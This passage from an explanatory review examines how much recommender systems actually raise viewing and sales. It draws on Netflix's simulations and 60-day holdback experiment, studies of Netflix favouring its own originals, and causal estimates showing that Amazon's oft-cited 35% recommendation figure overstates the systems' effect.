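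Zielnicki and colleagues say their estimated losses are probably lower bounds. The bonus in the model reflects subscribers' trust in today's recommendations, and the simulation holds it fixed. Someone who kept seeing random titles would soon stop paying attention to them, and viewing would fall further. The 4% estimate, however, is probably too high for a return to Netflix's real 2015 system. The simulation used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, whereas the real system combined several algorithms, including one for trends and one that arranged the page.

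Under this measure, someone who watches one episode and someone who watches seven in a row both count as one day with a play. If the main harm of streaming is that people stay up for a few more episodes than they intended, almost all of that harm would not show up in this measure. Zielnicki and colleagues also make no precise claim about welfare, since their model doesn't specify why a recommendation raises the chance of a play.

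### Why a recommended title gets more plays

Zielnicki and colleagues also broke down the success of individual titles. They compared the chance that a title gets a play from the users to whom Netflix recommends it with the chance that an average user would play it without a recommendation. For a typical recommended title, the gap has three parts:

- Selection (51.3%): Netflix picks people who would be more likely to watch the title anyway.
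- Exposure (6.8%): seeing the title recommended makes even an average user more likely to watch it.
- Targeting (41.9%): the recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix picks than on an average user.

Suppose 10 in 100,000 average users would play a certain film today without a recommendation. According to the model, recommending it to them would about triple that, to 30. If those 20 extra plays are 6.8% of the gap between average users without the recommendation and Netflix's chosen users with it, the whole gap is about 294 plays. So about 304 in 100,000 of the users Netflix picks play the film when it is recommended to them. Without the recommendation, about 161 in 100,000 of them would play it.

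More than half of the plays from people who get the recommendation would have happened without it, and many of the others replace a play of another title. A system that influences most viewing hours can therefore have a modest effect on how often people watch.

Netflix also appears to have limited power to make people watch just anything. Recommending the film to 100,000 average users adds 20 plays, compared with 143 when the system picks the audience. Part of this difference follows from the model's assumption that recommending a given title in a given position multiplies the odds of a play by the same factor for every user, which adds the most plays where the odds were already good. Good targeting isn't necessarily benign, because a system that finds the people most likely to respond to a title will find both those who love it and those who can't stop once they start.

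Targeting helps moderately popular titles most. The biggest hits appeal to nearly everyone, so targeting them adds little, and the most obscure titles may be too niche to target well. Series gain slightly more than films, and children's titles gain more than other titles.

### Sixty days of updates

The best evidence on whether further optimisation increases viewing is a holdback experiment Netflix ran from February to April 2025. For 60 days, part of a sample of 8,559,252 subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the rest received every update Netflix released. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports the results.

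The updates were routine. Netflix changed the design and training of its ranking models, gave them new input data, and built specialised rankers for parts of the interface. It also changed how much weight training gives to actions such as plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of better prediction and changes to what the models were trained to optimise.

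| Measure per subscriber | Change due to the updates |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with a play | +0.21% |
| Plays, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Distinct titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Thumbs up given | +0.57% |

For someone who watches an hour and a half a day, 0.37% is 20 seconds a day. Across the 97 billion hours watched in the first half of 2026, it would be about 360 million hours.

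Unlike the simulation, this experiment also provides some evidence about long evenings of viewing. Hours rose more than days with a play, so viewing per active day went up by about 0.16%, or 9 seconds in an hour and a half. The number of distinct titles rose three times as fast as hours, so the average title got slightly less time. We would expect time per title to rise if the updates had worked by drawing people deeper into one series, so they seem mainly to have led people to try more titles.

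Subscribers found more titles that they kept watching and more that they gave a thumbs up, as the table shows. However, the share of played titles that they watched for 30 minutes was slightly lower, as was the share that they gave a thumbs up. The shares watched for 15 or 45 minutes did not change detectably, nor did the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down.

One explanation is that the extra titles were marginal. In both groups, the more titles a subscriber had already played, the less they tended to like the next one, so anything that gets people to play more will lower the average even if every recommendation has improved. The researchers tried to correct for this but could not establish whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse than those they replaced. Subscribers can also give a thumbs up to a show they wish they had switched off sooner, so none of these measures shows whether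 they welcomed the extra viewing. Experiments that switch off autoplay test that more directly.

The updates also shifted recommendations and plays from the most-played 5% of titles, which the study called superstars, to the next 45%, the middle tail. Recommendations and plays for the bottom half, the long tail, hardly changed. None of the updates was designed to do this. The study's explanation is that a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data to predict who would enjoy a less popular title. A better model needs less data, so it can match moderately popular titles to the people who would enjoy them, but the least popular titles still have too few viewers to learn from.

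The index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations but by only 1.2% for plays. People apparently kept finding many of the hits themselves, which is further evidence that they don't simply watch what they are shown.

### Are the returns drying up?

Both Netflix studies report days with a play, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether more optimisation keeps raising use. In the simulation, ten years of progress since matrix factorisation raised days with a play by about 4%, or 0.4% a year. In the holdback experiment, two months of updates raised them by 0.21%, a rate of nearly 1.3% a year. The recent rate is about three times the decade's average, so these data give no sign of diminishing returns.

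This comparison uses a simulated estimate and an experimental result, and the simulation could be wrong. But it would have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion. At the recent pace, better recommendations would have raised viewing by nearly 13% over ten years, which is more than the simulated gap between the current system and no personalisation at all. If the real 2015 system was better than the plain matrix factorisation used in the simulation, the true average gain over the decade was even smaller, and the recent pace is faster still by comparison.

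A more serious weakness is that the recent rate comes from a single 60-day period. Netflix runs such holdbacks regularly, and this one may have shown a larger gain than most. The 0.21% is an average over the whole period, including the early weeks when few updates had gone out, so it may understate the gap at the end. Novelty could have inflated it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt warn that existing members often respond to any change in their recommendations because it shows them titles they hadn't come across, and that this response is a poor guide to the longer term. The effects in the holdback stayed level or grew from week to week, which is evidence against a burst of novelty at the start. But new updates kept arriving, and each could have added a little novelty.

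It is also unclear whether the gains from six such periods would add up to a year's gain. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?*, a guide to this kind of experiment, explains that the gains from separate improvements often don't add up because two changes may produce the same extra plays, or one may partly undo the other. A holdback avoids this problem for changes made within its 60 days by testing them all together, but it can't show how much of their combined gain will remain after the next period's changes.

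Adding up the gains measured in ordinary A/B tests would overstate the real total, as Chou and colleagues explain, because a firm launches the version that scored highest, and the highest score is usually partly due to luck. They devised a correction that uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another part to measure it. They used it on 123 past Netflix tests to compare rules for deciding what to launch. A new rule would have increased the total gain in the company's main long-term metric by an estimated 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

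Netflix runs thousands of tests a year to select among versions, much as in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. These studies do not show that this selection has changed subscribers' tastes.

Researchers have some evidence about how well a 60-day result predicts later effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought effects rarely change direction over time. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that in 95% of cases the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The size of an effect is less stable than its direction, particularly for measures of whether people keep coming back.

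The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list include changes in how a platform treats low-quality content. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. A gain from more tempting but worse recommendations might reverse in the same way, and 60 days could be too short to show the reversal.

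Netflix paid everyone who produced the two main estimates. Zielnicki and four colleagues were employees with a financial stake in the company, Aridor was a paid contractor, and all six people behind the holdback study were employees. The direction of any bias is hard to judge, since Netflix has reason to emphasise its recommender's power to investors and downplay it to regulators. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis, and Netflix decides which of its experiments to make public.

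A newer test supports the view that gains continue but are small. In *GenPage*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced Netflix's chain of separate models with a single transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) that composes the whole home page row by row. In a 14-day test, the best of five versions raised the engagement metric Netflix uses for launch decisions by 0.24% (95% confidence interval 0.17% to 0.30%). They call this "one of the largest algorithm-driven gains in recent years". They don't define the metric, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the 0.21% from the holdback. But if 0.24% is exceptional for a single change, most of Netflix's progress must come from many smaller ones. At the holdback's pace, someone who watches on 250 days a year would add about three days in a year.

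More computing power alone may not make recommendations improve much faster. Making the GenPage model about seven times larger reduced its prediction error (training loss) by 1.3%. Giving it more and better-organised information about each user reduced the error by about 6.9%. The version in the live test learned to predict the value of each item in turn. Wang and colleagues were working on a version that uses reinforcement learning to optimise the page as a whole, but had not yet tried it on subscribers.

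Netflix has tuned the rewards that GenPage learns from to match long-term satisfaction. A series that someone binges in one night earns a higher reward than a film that someone abandons after ten minutes. That is surely the right guess about which one the viewer enjoyed more, but as in the two-selves model, a long session doesn't prove satisfaction.

GenPage changed the mix of new and established titles, of series and films, and of titles with higher and lower "engagement quality" on the page, which its designers had not intended. Wang and colleagues suspected that sharper personalisation caused these shifts by exposing flaws in older parts of the system, such as the rewards, but they had not yet confirmed it.

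## Netflix's promotion of its own productions

Netflix owns some of its titles and licenses the rest for a limited time, so it has reasons to care which ones people choose beyond how well they suit each viewer. The experiments described so far do not account for this. Netflix might give its own productions more prominence than comparable titles from other studios, a practice known as self-preferencing. If it does, its ranking does not purely maximise engagement, and its experiments are a less direct test of the effects of doing so.

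### From posted DVDs to originals

Cost influenced Netflix's recommendations long before the company produced its own films and series. When Netflix rented DVDs by post, its recommender filtered out films that were out of stock. Bourreau and Gaudin (2018) recount in *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* that this steered customers away from new releases and towards discs the company had already bought.

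Netflix added streaming in 2007 and released *House of Cards*, its first big commissioned series, in 2013. It followed with *Stranger Things*, *The Crown* and films such as *The Irishman*, according to *Written Testimony of Ted Sarandos, Co-Chief Executive Officer, Netflix* (2026), submitted to the US Senate. An original is any title that Netflix produces or releases under its own brand, so it may have begun at another studio. Sony had planned a summer release for *Thrash*, a shark film that was one of Netflix's biggest hits of early 2026, but Netflix bought it when it was almost finished, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Viewership in 2026* (2026).

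In 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down, as Boykis describes in the newsletter *Normcore Tech*. Ratings had already lost much of their importance. Todd Yellin, then a Netflix product executive, said in Next TV's *TCA* that they counted "a little bit", but less than what people watched, how much of it they watched and how long they waited before watching more.

Netflix was spending mostly on originals well before its viewers were mostly watching them. Fortune (2018) reported that about 85% of its content spending went to originals, while more than 80% of its streams were of licensed shows such as *The Office*. The viewing figure came from a research firm that measured only viewing on desktop computers in the United States, as Tubefilter (2018) pointed out, so it may not represent people watching on televisions.

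Content spending has since risen from $12 billion in 2018 to a planned $20 billion in 2026. Most of the 2026 budget is for new releases, and the rest is for licensed titles already shown elsewhere (Sarandos (2026), in *Questions for the Record*). In the second half of 2025, viewing of originals rose 9% from a year earlier, while total viewing rose 2%, or 1.5 billion hours, to 96 billion (Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter*). If originals had made up half of all viewing a year earlier, they would have gained about 4.3 billion hours and licensed titles would have lost about 2.8 billion.

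A change in either the ranking or the catalogue could produce a shift like that. Value the Markets' *Netflix Hits $12.05B in Q4 2025, Exceeding Financial Goals* reports management's explanation that Netflix had licensed unusually many titles while production was disrupted in 2023 and 2024, and that fewer were available afterwards.

### What Netflix tells its subscribers

As early as 2013, a *New York Times* article, which Bourreau and Gaudin cite, raised the possibility that Netflix's algorithms favoured the work it commissions. *House of Cards* was supposedly on most subscribers' recommendation lists whatever they had watched before. The concern returned in February 2026, when the Senate examined Netflix's plan to buy Warner Bros. Rev's transcript, *Netflix-Warner Brothers Merger Hearing*, includes a warning that the merged firm could favour its own content in recommendations, and that even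 small changes in visibility could affect competition. Netflix later declined to raise its offer.

Netflix's help page on recommendations describes a system that estimates how likely a member is to enjoy each title, then presents "the best possible ordering". The listed inputs include viewing history, similar members' tastes, the time of day, the device and facts about the title such as its genre and cast. The page doesn't list Netflix's ownership of a title as an input, but doesn't rule it out. It first says the system predicts what members will enjoy, and later what they are "most likely to watch", which is the same gap between value and engagement that the theoretical models describe.

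*The Real Story Behind Netflix's Top 10 Lists* reports that Yellin firmly rejected the narrower charge that the lists are a gimmick for promoting Netflix's most expensive originals, and that he thought people misunderstood the algorithm. Producers whose Netflix shows failed have blamed the algorithm for burying them. Neither side has published evidence that would settle this, so the best available test comes from outsiders.

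### Originals in the Top 10

Netflix introduced daily Top 10 lists in 2020. According to TheWrap's *70% of Netflix's Top 10 Titles Over First Month of Daily Lists*, originals made up 70% of the titles on the lists in the first month. That figure means little without knowing how popular those titles would have been without Netflix's promotion.

*Dissecting Netflix's Self-Preferencing* (Leung, Qi and Strumpf, 2025) found that Netflix originals were substantially more likely to reach the Top 10 than other titles with similar popularity outside Netflix. This advantage was about as large as the effect of outside popularity, especially for series. The study combined Netflix's weekly US catalogue from 2016 to 2025, its official Top 10 lists since 2021, Wikipedia page views as a measure of each title's outside popularity, and viewing records from tens of millions of American smart TVs.

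Leung and colleagues interpret this as self-preferencing, but Netflix compiles the lists from viewing figures. If Netflix counts honestly, the finding means that originals get more viewing on Netflix per Wikipedia reader than licensed titles do. Promotion is one of several possible causes.

Exclusivity is the most obvious reason, other than promotion, that a Netflix original might reach the Top 10 when an equally popular licensed series does not. Suppose two series each attract 100,000 Wikipedia readers a week and have ten viewers for every reader, or a million viewers each. If the original is available only on Netflix, all its viewers watch it there. If the licensed series is also on two other services and its viewers divide evenly, only about 333,000 watch it on Netflix. If the Top 10 threshold is 500,000 viewers, only the original makes the list, even if Netflix promotes both equally.

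Newness could have a similar effect. Netflix releases an original all at once and people watch it within a few weeks. People watch an old sitcom and read its Wikipedia page at a steadier rate, and many of those readers saw it years ago on television. Netflix's weekly lists also count each season separately, so a nine-season sitcom with nine million views spread evenly across its seasons has a million per season and ranks below a new original with three million. Counting by season might partly explain why the gap is larger for series than for films.

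The Wikipedia measure could also make the bias look smaller than it is. When Netflix promotes a show heavily, more people look it up, which raises the show's apparent outside popularity. Adjusting for page views then removes some of the effect that the study is meant to detect. Without knowing the size of the errors in each direction, it isn't possible to say how much of the gap is favouritism.

In the second part of the study, Leung and colleagues found that entering the Top 10 increased a title's later viewing. They used a difference-in-differences method, matching each title that entered the list with similar titles and comparing how viewing changed around the date of entry. For example, if viewing of the listed title rises from 100 to 130 while viewing of similar titles rises from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is 20.

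The method assumes that viewing of the two titles would have followed the same path without the list. This is a strong assumption because a title enters the list when its viewing is surging, so some of the later viewing may come from word of mouth that was already spreading. Still, a prominent row on the home page probably attracts some viewers.

In a revised version of the study, Leung, Qi and Strumpf (2026) add that the effect is weaker on televisions with a long history of Netflix viewing. They attribute this to personalised recommendations replacing the general list for these households. Heavy viewers may also have seen the hit already. The 2025 version reported a stronger effect for originals than for other titles, a result the 2026 abstract no longer mentions.

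In either version, the Top 10 is a poor guide to the rest of the home page. It is essentially the popularity baseline, showing everyone in the country the same titles, while the other rows are personalised. Netflix could favour its own productions in the personalised ranking but not in the Top 10, or the reverse. People outside the company also lack good data on audiences. In *Exploring VoD Services through Data Donations*, van Es, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticise Netflix for releasing figures selectively, and cite interview and survey research that casts doubt on the industry's claim that recommenders largely dictate what people choose. To get around the lack of data, they asked 401 Dutch panel members for their viewing histories, and 126 sent them.

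Regular viewers might also see many originals because they prefer them. In a survey by S&P Global (2023), 52% of people who used Netflix at least weekly said they most enjoyed original series, compared with 42% of less frequent users. Even a neutral ranking would therefore show regular viewers more originals, although they may have acquired the taste from what Netflix showed them.

The 2025 study also suggests a motive for Netflix to promote its own series. Subscribers became significantly more likely to cancel when a licensed series left the catalogue, whereas the departure of a film had a small and even slightly favourable effect. Netflix therefore has good reason to shift its audience to series that no licensor can withdraw. But it can't go too far, because licensed series evidently keep people subscribed, and hiding them would also lead to cancellations.

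### Why a streaming service might tilt its ranking

The economists Bourreau and Gaudin have modelled this temptation. In their model, a service charges a flat subscription and buys content from two suppliers, A and B, paying each a royalty on the amount people watch. Every viewer has an ideal mix of the two. Some want only A, some only B, and the rest are spread evenly in between. A subscription is worth v to a viewer who gets the ideal mix. If the service recommends a different mix, the viewer loses t times the square of the difference in A's share of viewing.

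When B's royalty exceeds A's by Δ, the most profitable policy is to tilt everyone's mix towards A by

tilt = Δ / (Δ + 2t)

up to the point where a viewer watches only A. The service must then cut its price by t × tilt² to stop people from leaving. With v = $15 and t = $4, the model gives:

| Policy | Royalty for A | Royalty for B | Tilt towards A | Viewing that goes to A | Subscription price | Profit per viewer |
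|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal mix for everyone | $2 | $4 | 0 | 50% | $15.00 | $12.00 |
| Most profitable mix | $2 | $4 | 20 points | 68% | $14.84 | $12.20 |
| Service owns A | $0 | $8 | 50 points | 88% | $14.00 | $13.00 |

In the second row, a viewer who would ideally watch equal amounts of A and B gets 70% A and 30% B. The viewer loses 16 cents' worth of enjoyment, and the service saves more than that in royalties. In the third row, the service owns A and pays nothing for it, while B's royalty rises to $8 because B no longer has an outside rival. The service responds by showing half its viewers only its own productions.

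Viewers in this model can look for titles themselves, which takes some effort. If they would pay 16 cents to avoid that effort, they will accept a tilt of at most 20 points, even at the royalties in the third row. Search therefore protects people from a biased ranking, provided they know it is biased. Bourreau and Gaudin assume that they do, so the service has to compensate them with a lower price. Real subscribers, however, can't compare their home page with an unbiased one.

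In the model, a service can also profit from the ability to steer viewers without using it. If the service always recommended the ideal mix, two independent suppliers could each charge $15 and leave it with no profit. If it can steer viewers to the cheaper supplier, the suppliers undercut each other until both charge $4. When royalties are equal, the service does best by recommending the ideal mix, so an audit would find no bias in its recommendations.

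Gambato and Sandrini (2024), in *Not as Good as It Used to Be*, model a streaming service whose suppliers differ in quality. Better content commands a higher price, so the service steers viewers towards worse content to hold that price down. If nothing restrains the service, suppliers lose their incentive to improve. Viewers can restrain it by leaving, particularly when the difference in quality is large, and a good supplier can do so by withdrawing its work and selling directly. Content can get worse in this way even if no viewer is hooked. ZEW, where Gambato works, acknowledges in *Streaming Platforms*, its summary of the research, that nobody can confirm the incentive empirically while the algorithms remain private.

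Aridor and Gonçalves (2022), in *Recommenders' Originals*, analyse what happens when a platform that recommends other firms' goods starts producing its own. They find that the platform steers consumers towards its own goods, the other producers change how much they invest, and consumers end up worse off. Forcing the platform to separate the two businesses doesn't always help.

Any model based on royalties has a serious problem when applied to Netflix, which licenses titles for a fixed fee, as Drugov and Jeon (2026) point out in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, citing its annual report. Once Netflix has paid for *The Office*, another hour of it costs no more in licence fees than another hour of *Stranger Things*. Drugov and Jeon argue that Netflix and its licensors would choose fixed fees to avoid biased recommendations, which make the service less valuable to subscribers and so leave less money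 for the two sides to share.

Bias towards originals can still be profitable over time, because recommendations shape what viewers think of the catalogue when the outside studio's licence comes up for renewal. Drugov and Jeon identify two effects. Recommending an original convinces more viewers that Netflix's own productions suit them, so Netflix would lose less if negotiations failed and can bargain for a lower fee. Recommending whichever content is better on average makes more viewers expect to enjoy the full service, so they will pay more for it. The first effect always favours recommending originals, but the second favours recommending the outside studio's content if it is better. The second effect matters more when the platform has a stronger bargaining position.

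For example, suppose a platform's own content is the better match for 30% of viewers and the outside studio's is better for the other 70%. Let α be the platform's negotiated share of the gains from a deal. Under Drugov and Jeon's formulas, a platform with α = 0.6 recommends its own content to 54% of viewers, which is self-preferencing. At α = 0.9 it recommends its own content to only 12%, which favours the outside studio. At α of about 0.71 the two effects cancel and the recommendations are unbiased. In this model, a platform with more bargaining power is therefore less likely to favour its own content, which is the opposite of what most critics of Netflix would expect.

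### Spotify and Pandora

Music services have the incentive that Netflix lacks, because they pay royalties that depend on what people play. There is also more direct evidence that they steer listeners. Spotify's own playlists are very influential. They have 90% of the followers of the thousand most popular public playlists, according to a figure that Drugov and Jeon cite.

Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, tested Spotify's New Music Friday playlist for bias by comparing the later success of songs that its curators had ranked equally. Songs from independent labels did worse than songs from major labels in the same position, so the curators had ranked them higher than their commercial prospects justified. Spotify may have favoured these smaller suppliers to strengthen its bargaining position against the major labels, or simply to make the playlist more varied.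 This is a better test than comparing Top 10 entries with Wikipedia readership, because it uses the platform's own ranking and then checks the outcome. Netflix could quickly run the same test on its home page.

Spotify also sells prominence openly. Gambato and Sandrini describe its Discovery Mode, in which an artist or label nominates a song and Spotify takes a commission on the song's streams in the parts of the service where the programme is active.

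In 2014 the online radio service Pandora agreed to play more music from Merlin, a coalition of independent labels, in return for lower royalties. It had also run "steering experiments", changing how often listeners heard particular record companies' music. The total time people spent listening hardly changed, and in most cases the difference was not statistically significant. Bourreau and Gaudin rely on this result to justify treating total consumption as fixed. Pandora presented the experiments in a legal proceeding, where it had an interest in showing record companies that it could do without them. Even so, the experiments indicate that a recommender can substantially change whose songs people hear with very little effect on how long they listen.

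### Hours per member

If promoting originals hooked subscribers, one might expect the average member to be watching more. The table gives a rough estimate of viewing per member, based on Netflix's half-yearly viewing reports, which start with the first half of 2023. Each figure is the total hours viewed divided by the number of paid members at the end of the period.

| Period | Hours viewed | Paid members | Hours per member per day |
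|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 93 billion | 238 million | 2.2 |
| Second half of 2024 | 94.5 billion | 302 million | 1.7 |
| Second half of 2025 | 96 billion | 325 million | 1.6 |

Much of this apparent fall of about a quarter is probably an accounting effect. In 2023 Netflix began to stop households from sharing passwords. If two households that each watched an hour a day had shared one account, that account showed two hours. When both pay, Netflix has two members at an hour each, even though total viewing is the same. The decline is therefore not evidence that people have lost interest, but it does make a large rise in viewing per person unlikely.

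Total hours don't have this problem. They grew by 1.5% in 2025 and by 2% in the year to the first half of 2026 (Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026)). In the holdback experiment in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, two months of better recommendations raised hours by 0.37%. At that pace, better recommendations would add about 2.2% a year, slightly more than all the growth in viewing, even though Netflix was also gaining members. Either these gains don't fully accumulate, or they have been offsetting a decline from other causes.

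Weaker hits could be one such cause. Luminate's *How Netflix Market Share of Film & TV Originals Compares* (2025) estimates that viewing of Netflix's original series fell by 39% between 2022 and 2024, and that of its original films by 12%. The biggest series of 2024, *Fool Me Once*, drew a far smaller audience than *Stranger Things* and *Ozark* had in 2022. Netflix controlled its home page throughout this period, so prominence there could not make up for weaker titles.

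Investors have noticed the slow growth. In July 2026 the shares fell more than 8% after the results, and one analyst complained to TheWrap that podcasts and other new formats had not raised hours per member. Greg Peters, the other co-chief executive, answered that "all hours are not created equal". Live events take up about 5% of Netflix's content budget and about 1% of its viewing hours, but they account for six of its ten best days for new sign-ups in the past five years. Netflix will now publish its viewing report once a year instead of twice.

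### Is Netflix still a fair test?

A company that wanted only to maximise viewing would not spend 5% of its budget on 1% of the hours. One could therefore argue that Netflix is weak evidence about whether optimising engagement produces addictive or harmful content, since its ranking serves profit and a system that optimised only engagement might be far more gripping.

The engagement Netflix loses by favouring its originals depends on how close they are in appeal to the alternatives. The choice model that Zielnicki and colleagues fitted to Netflix data can illustrate this. In a hypothetical case, a licensed title has an appeal of −1, an original has an appeal of −1.1, and a recommendation adds 1 to either. If Netflix recommends the licensed title, 57% of viewers play something and 14% play the original. If it recommends the original, 56% play something and 40% play the original. The original's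 audience nearly triples, while the share of viewers who play something falls by about one percentage point.

In a catalogue as large as Netflix's, many titles must appeal almost equally to any given viewer, and Netflix could favour its own among them with almost no loss of engagement. Favouring them more heavily would reduce engagement more, but a very large loss would tend to show up in Netflix's tests of viewing and retention. A system that purely maximised engagement would probably do somewhat better than the current one, though nothing in this evidence suggests that it would do several times better. The objection applies even less to the holdback result, because any constant preference for originals would have affected both groups.

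Netflix's ability to triple a title's audience is real influence, and some would say it is the kind people worry about. It matters a great deal to a studio whose series is rarely recommended, and it has cultural consequences if hundreds of millions of people see one company's productions first. But the prediction about addiction concerns how much people watch and whether they regret it. A recommender can strongly influence what people choose while total use stays almost constant, as apparently happened at Pandora. Netflix's reach is also limited. It had about 9% of television viewing in the United States at the end of 2025, against nearly 13% for YouTube, according to Sarandos, who was trying to persuade senators that Netflix was not dominant.

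Netflix's budget suggests a third interpretation, that better programmes do more for the business than better ranking. The company has spent over $20 billion in ten years on research and development to help members discover and choose titles (Sarandos), and it plans to spend about the same on content in 2026 alone. If its algorithm could keep people watching anything, Netflix would have little reason to pay for *Stranger Things* instead of buying cheap programmes.

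However, total budgets don't measure what the next dollar would achieve, and a recommender needs something good to recommend. The two kinds of spending are also connected. After *House of Cards* came out, Netflix executives looked at what its audience watched next. They expected *The West Wing* but were surprised to also find the sitcom *It's Always Sunny in Philadelphia* (Next TV). To the extent that such data influence which series Netflix commissions, optimisation for engagement also affects the catalogue, and experiments that only change the ranking can't measure that effect.

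## Amazon and other shops: how many clicks and sales recommendations cause

For twenty years, consultants, journalists and academics have repeated that 35% of what people buy on Amazon comes from its recommendations. This is Amazon's equivalent of Netflix's 80% figure, but outsiders can check claims about shops better, because Amazon's web addresses have shown how each shopper reached a page and other shops have let researchers hide recommendations from randomly chosen visitors. Most of these checks suggest that recommendations raise browsing or buying by 2% to 9%.

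### Where the 35% comes from

The 35% figure dates from 2006 or earlier. In December 2006 Greg Linden, a former Amazon engineer who had co-written its best-known paper on recommendations, quoted it in a blog post, *35% of sales from recommendations* (2006). He took it from an article about a startup, in which Matt Marshall attributed the figure to Amazon. In January 2006, in *The value of recommendations* (2006), Linden had written only that recommendations led to a "substantial percentage" of Amazon's sales. The blog Purple Motes described the 35% report as unsourced, but also quoted a comment in which Linden said personalisation contributed "well more than 20%" of sales in 2002.

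The consulting firm McKinsey gave the claim its authority. In *How retailers can keep up with consumers*, MacKenzie, Meyer and Noble (2013) wrote that 35% of purchases on Amazon and 75% of viewing on Netflix came from recommendations, but gave no source for either number. Researchers who study recommenders have repeated the Amazon figure, including Kartik Hosanagar in the University of Delaware's *Internet recommender systems* and Jesse Bockstedt in Goizueta Business School's *Why online recommendations make it easier to hit "buy"*. Anuj Kumar, who has run experiments on recommendations, called such estimates "hard to believe" in the University of Florida's *How helpful are product recommendations, really?* (2018).

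None of these sources explains what the figure counts. It most likely counts purchases that followed a click on a recommendation, which would give it the same flaw as Netflix's 80%. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a winter hat recommended beside them, but might well have searched for a hat anyway.

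Amazon's method, item-to-item collaborative filtering, makes this overlap especially likely because it recommends products that the same customers tend to view or buy. Gloves and hats go together in the data because people want both, so the system relies on the same correlation that inflates the count.

Fortune's *Amazon's recommendation secret* (2012) said that much of Amazon's 29% sales growth in one quarter of 2012 was arguably due to how thoroughly it had built recommendations into the site. But Amazon had been recommending products since the late 1990s, and its sales could have grown for many other reasons.

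### Sudden jumps in traffic

Sharma and colleagues studied how often people who clicked on an Amazon recommendation would have visited the product's page anyway. They used the browsing histories of 2.1 million people who had installed the Bing Toolbar in Internet Explorer and agreed to share their data. These people made 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products between September 2013 and May 2014. A code in each web address showed whether the visitor had arrived from a search, a recommendation or somewhere else.

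A simple count of these codes shows that about 30% of visits to product pages came from recommendations, which is close to the famous figure. For shoes and clothing, it was more than half. The overall share fell to about 25% over the winter holidays, perhaps because people shopping for particular gifts browse less.

To separate cause from coincidence, Sharma and colleagues used natural experiments, in which an outside event varies one factor much as random assignment would. They needed a sudden crowd of visitors to one product at a time when interest in the products recommended beside it had not changed. An author's television appearance won't do if it also sends people searching for the author's other books. They proceeded in four steps:

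1. They looked for days on which a product had at least five times its usual traffic, compared with its median day, the day before and the average of the previous week. They found 4,774 such jumps, affecting 4,126 products.
2. They kept a jump only if direct visits to each recommended product, meaning visits from searching or browsing, had stayed fairly flat over the week up to that day. The variation could be no more than 30% of the size of the jump. About 90% of the jumps passed.
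3. They divided the extra clicks on recommendations by the extra visits.
4. They applied this rate to the product's ordinary traffic in the week before the jump, and compared the result with the clicks it had actually received that week.

The third step is the estimator:

causal click rate = extra recommendation clicks / extra visits

Suppose that a novelist appears on television, and that the Amazon page for the new novel recommends an older one:

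| | Ordinary day | Day of the appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the new novel | 20 | 220 |
| Direct visits to the older novel | 10 | 10 |
| Clicks from the new novel to the older one | 2 | 7 |

The 200 extra visits produced 5 extra clicks, a rate of 2.5%. At that rate, the 20 visits on an ordinary day should produce 0.5 clicks, but there are 2. The other 1.5 must come from people who already wanted the older novel and would have found it another way, so the recommendation only saved them a search. In this example, the recommendation causes a quarter of the clicks on an ordinary day.

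The real data gave almost the same answer. The causal click rate was about 3%, and recommendations caused at most about a quarter of the clicks they received; the rest would have happened anyway. Since 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages came through recommendations, they caused about 8% of all visits to those pages. If the 35% figure counts clicks that ended in a purchase, and if the causal share is the same for purchases as for page views, recommendations caused about 9% of Amazon's sales, which would still be worth billions of dollars a year.

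Sharma and colleagues say "at least" because two of their simplifications overstate the effect of recommendations. In the fourth step, they apply the causal rate to every ordinary visitor, including those who would have found the second product anyway. They also study one product at a time, which ignores that shoppers would learn to search harder and recover some of the lost visits if Amazon removed recommendations from the whole site.

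The comparison in the fourth step could also make the causal share look too low. It assumes that the crowd on the day of the jump responds to recommendations as ordinary visitors do. If the crowd came for one thing and had no interest in browsing, its click rate would be low for that reason, and the true causal share would be higher than a quarter. Sharma and colleagues partly tested this assumption. They checked the price history of 30 of the products and found no noticeable discounts on the day, and leaving out the holiday season made no significant difference. But the crowds contained more people with a strong interest in that type of product, who might click on related items more or less than usual.

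The result has other limits. Toolbar users were not a random sample of shoppers, and encryption hid their purchases, so the result concerns only page views. Popular products and e-books were over-represented. Most jumps brought fewer than 100 visits, and a large fraction produced no clicks on recommendations. The method covers only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which was the same for everyone who opened the page. Amazon's personalised recommendations may have caused a larger share of their clicks.

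The same researchers later developed a method that does not depend on unusual crowds. *Split-door criterion* (2016) tests, over 15-day windows, whether daily visits to a product vary independently of direct visits to another product recommended on its page. If they do, shared demand is unlikely to be driving both, so the method counts clicks from the first product to the second as caused by the recommendation. More than 7,000 of 114,000 candidate windows passed. They covered over 5,000 products, distributed across Amazon's categories much like products in general.

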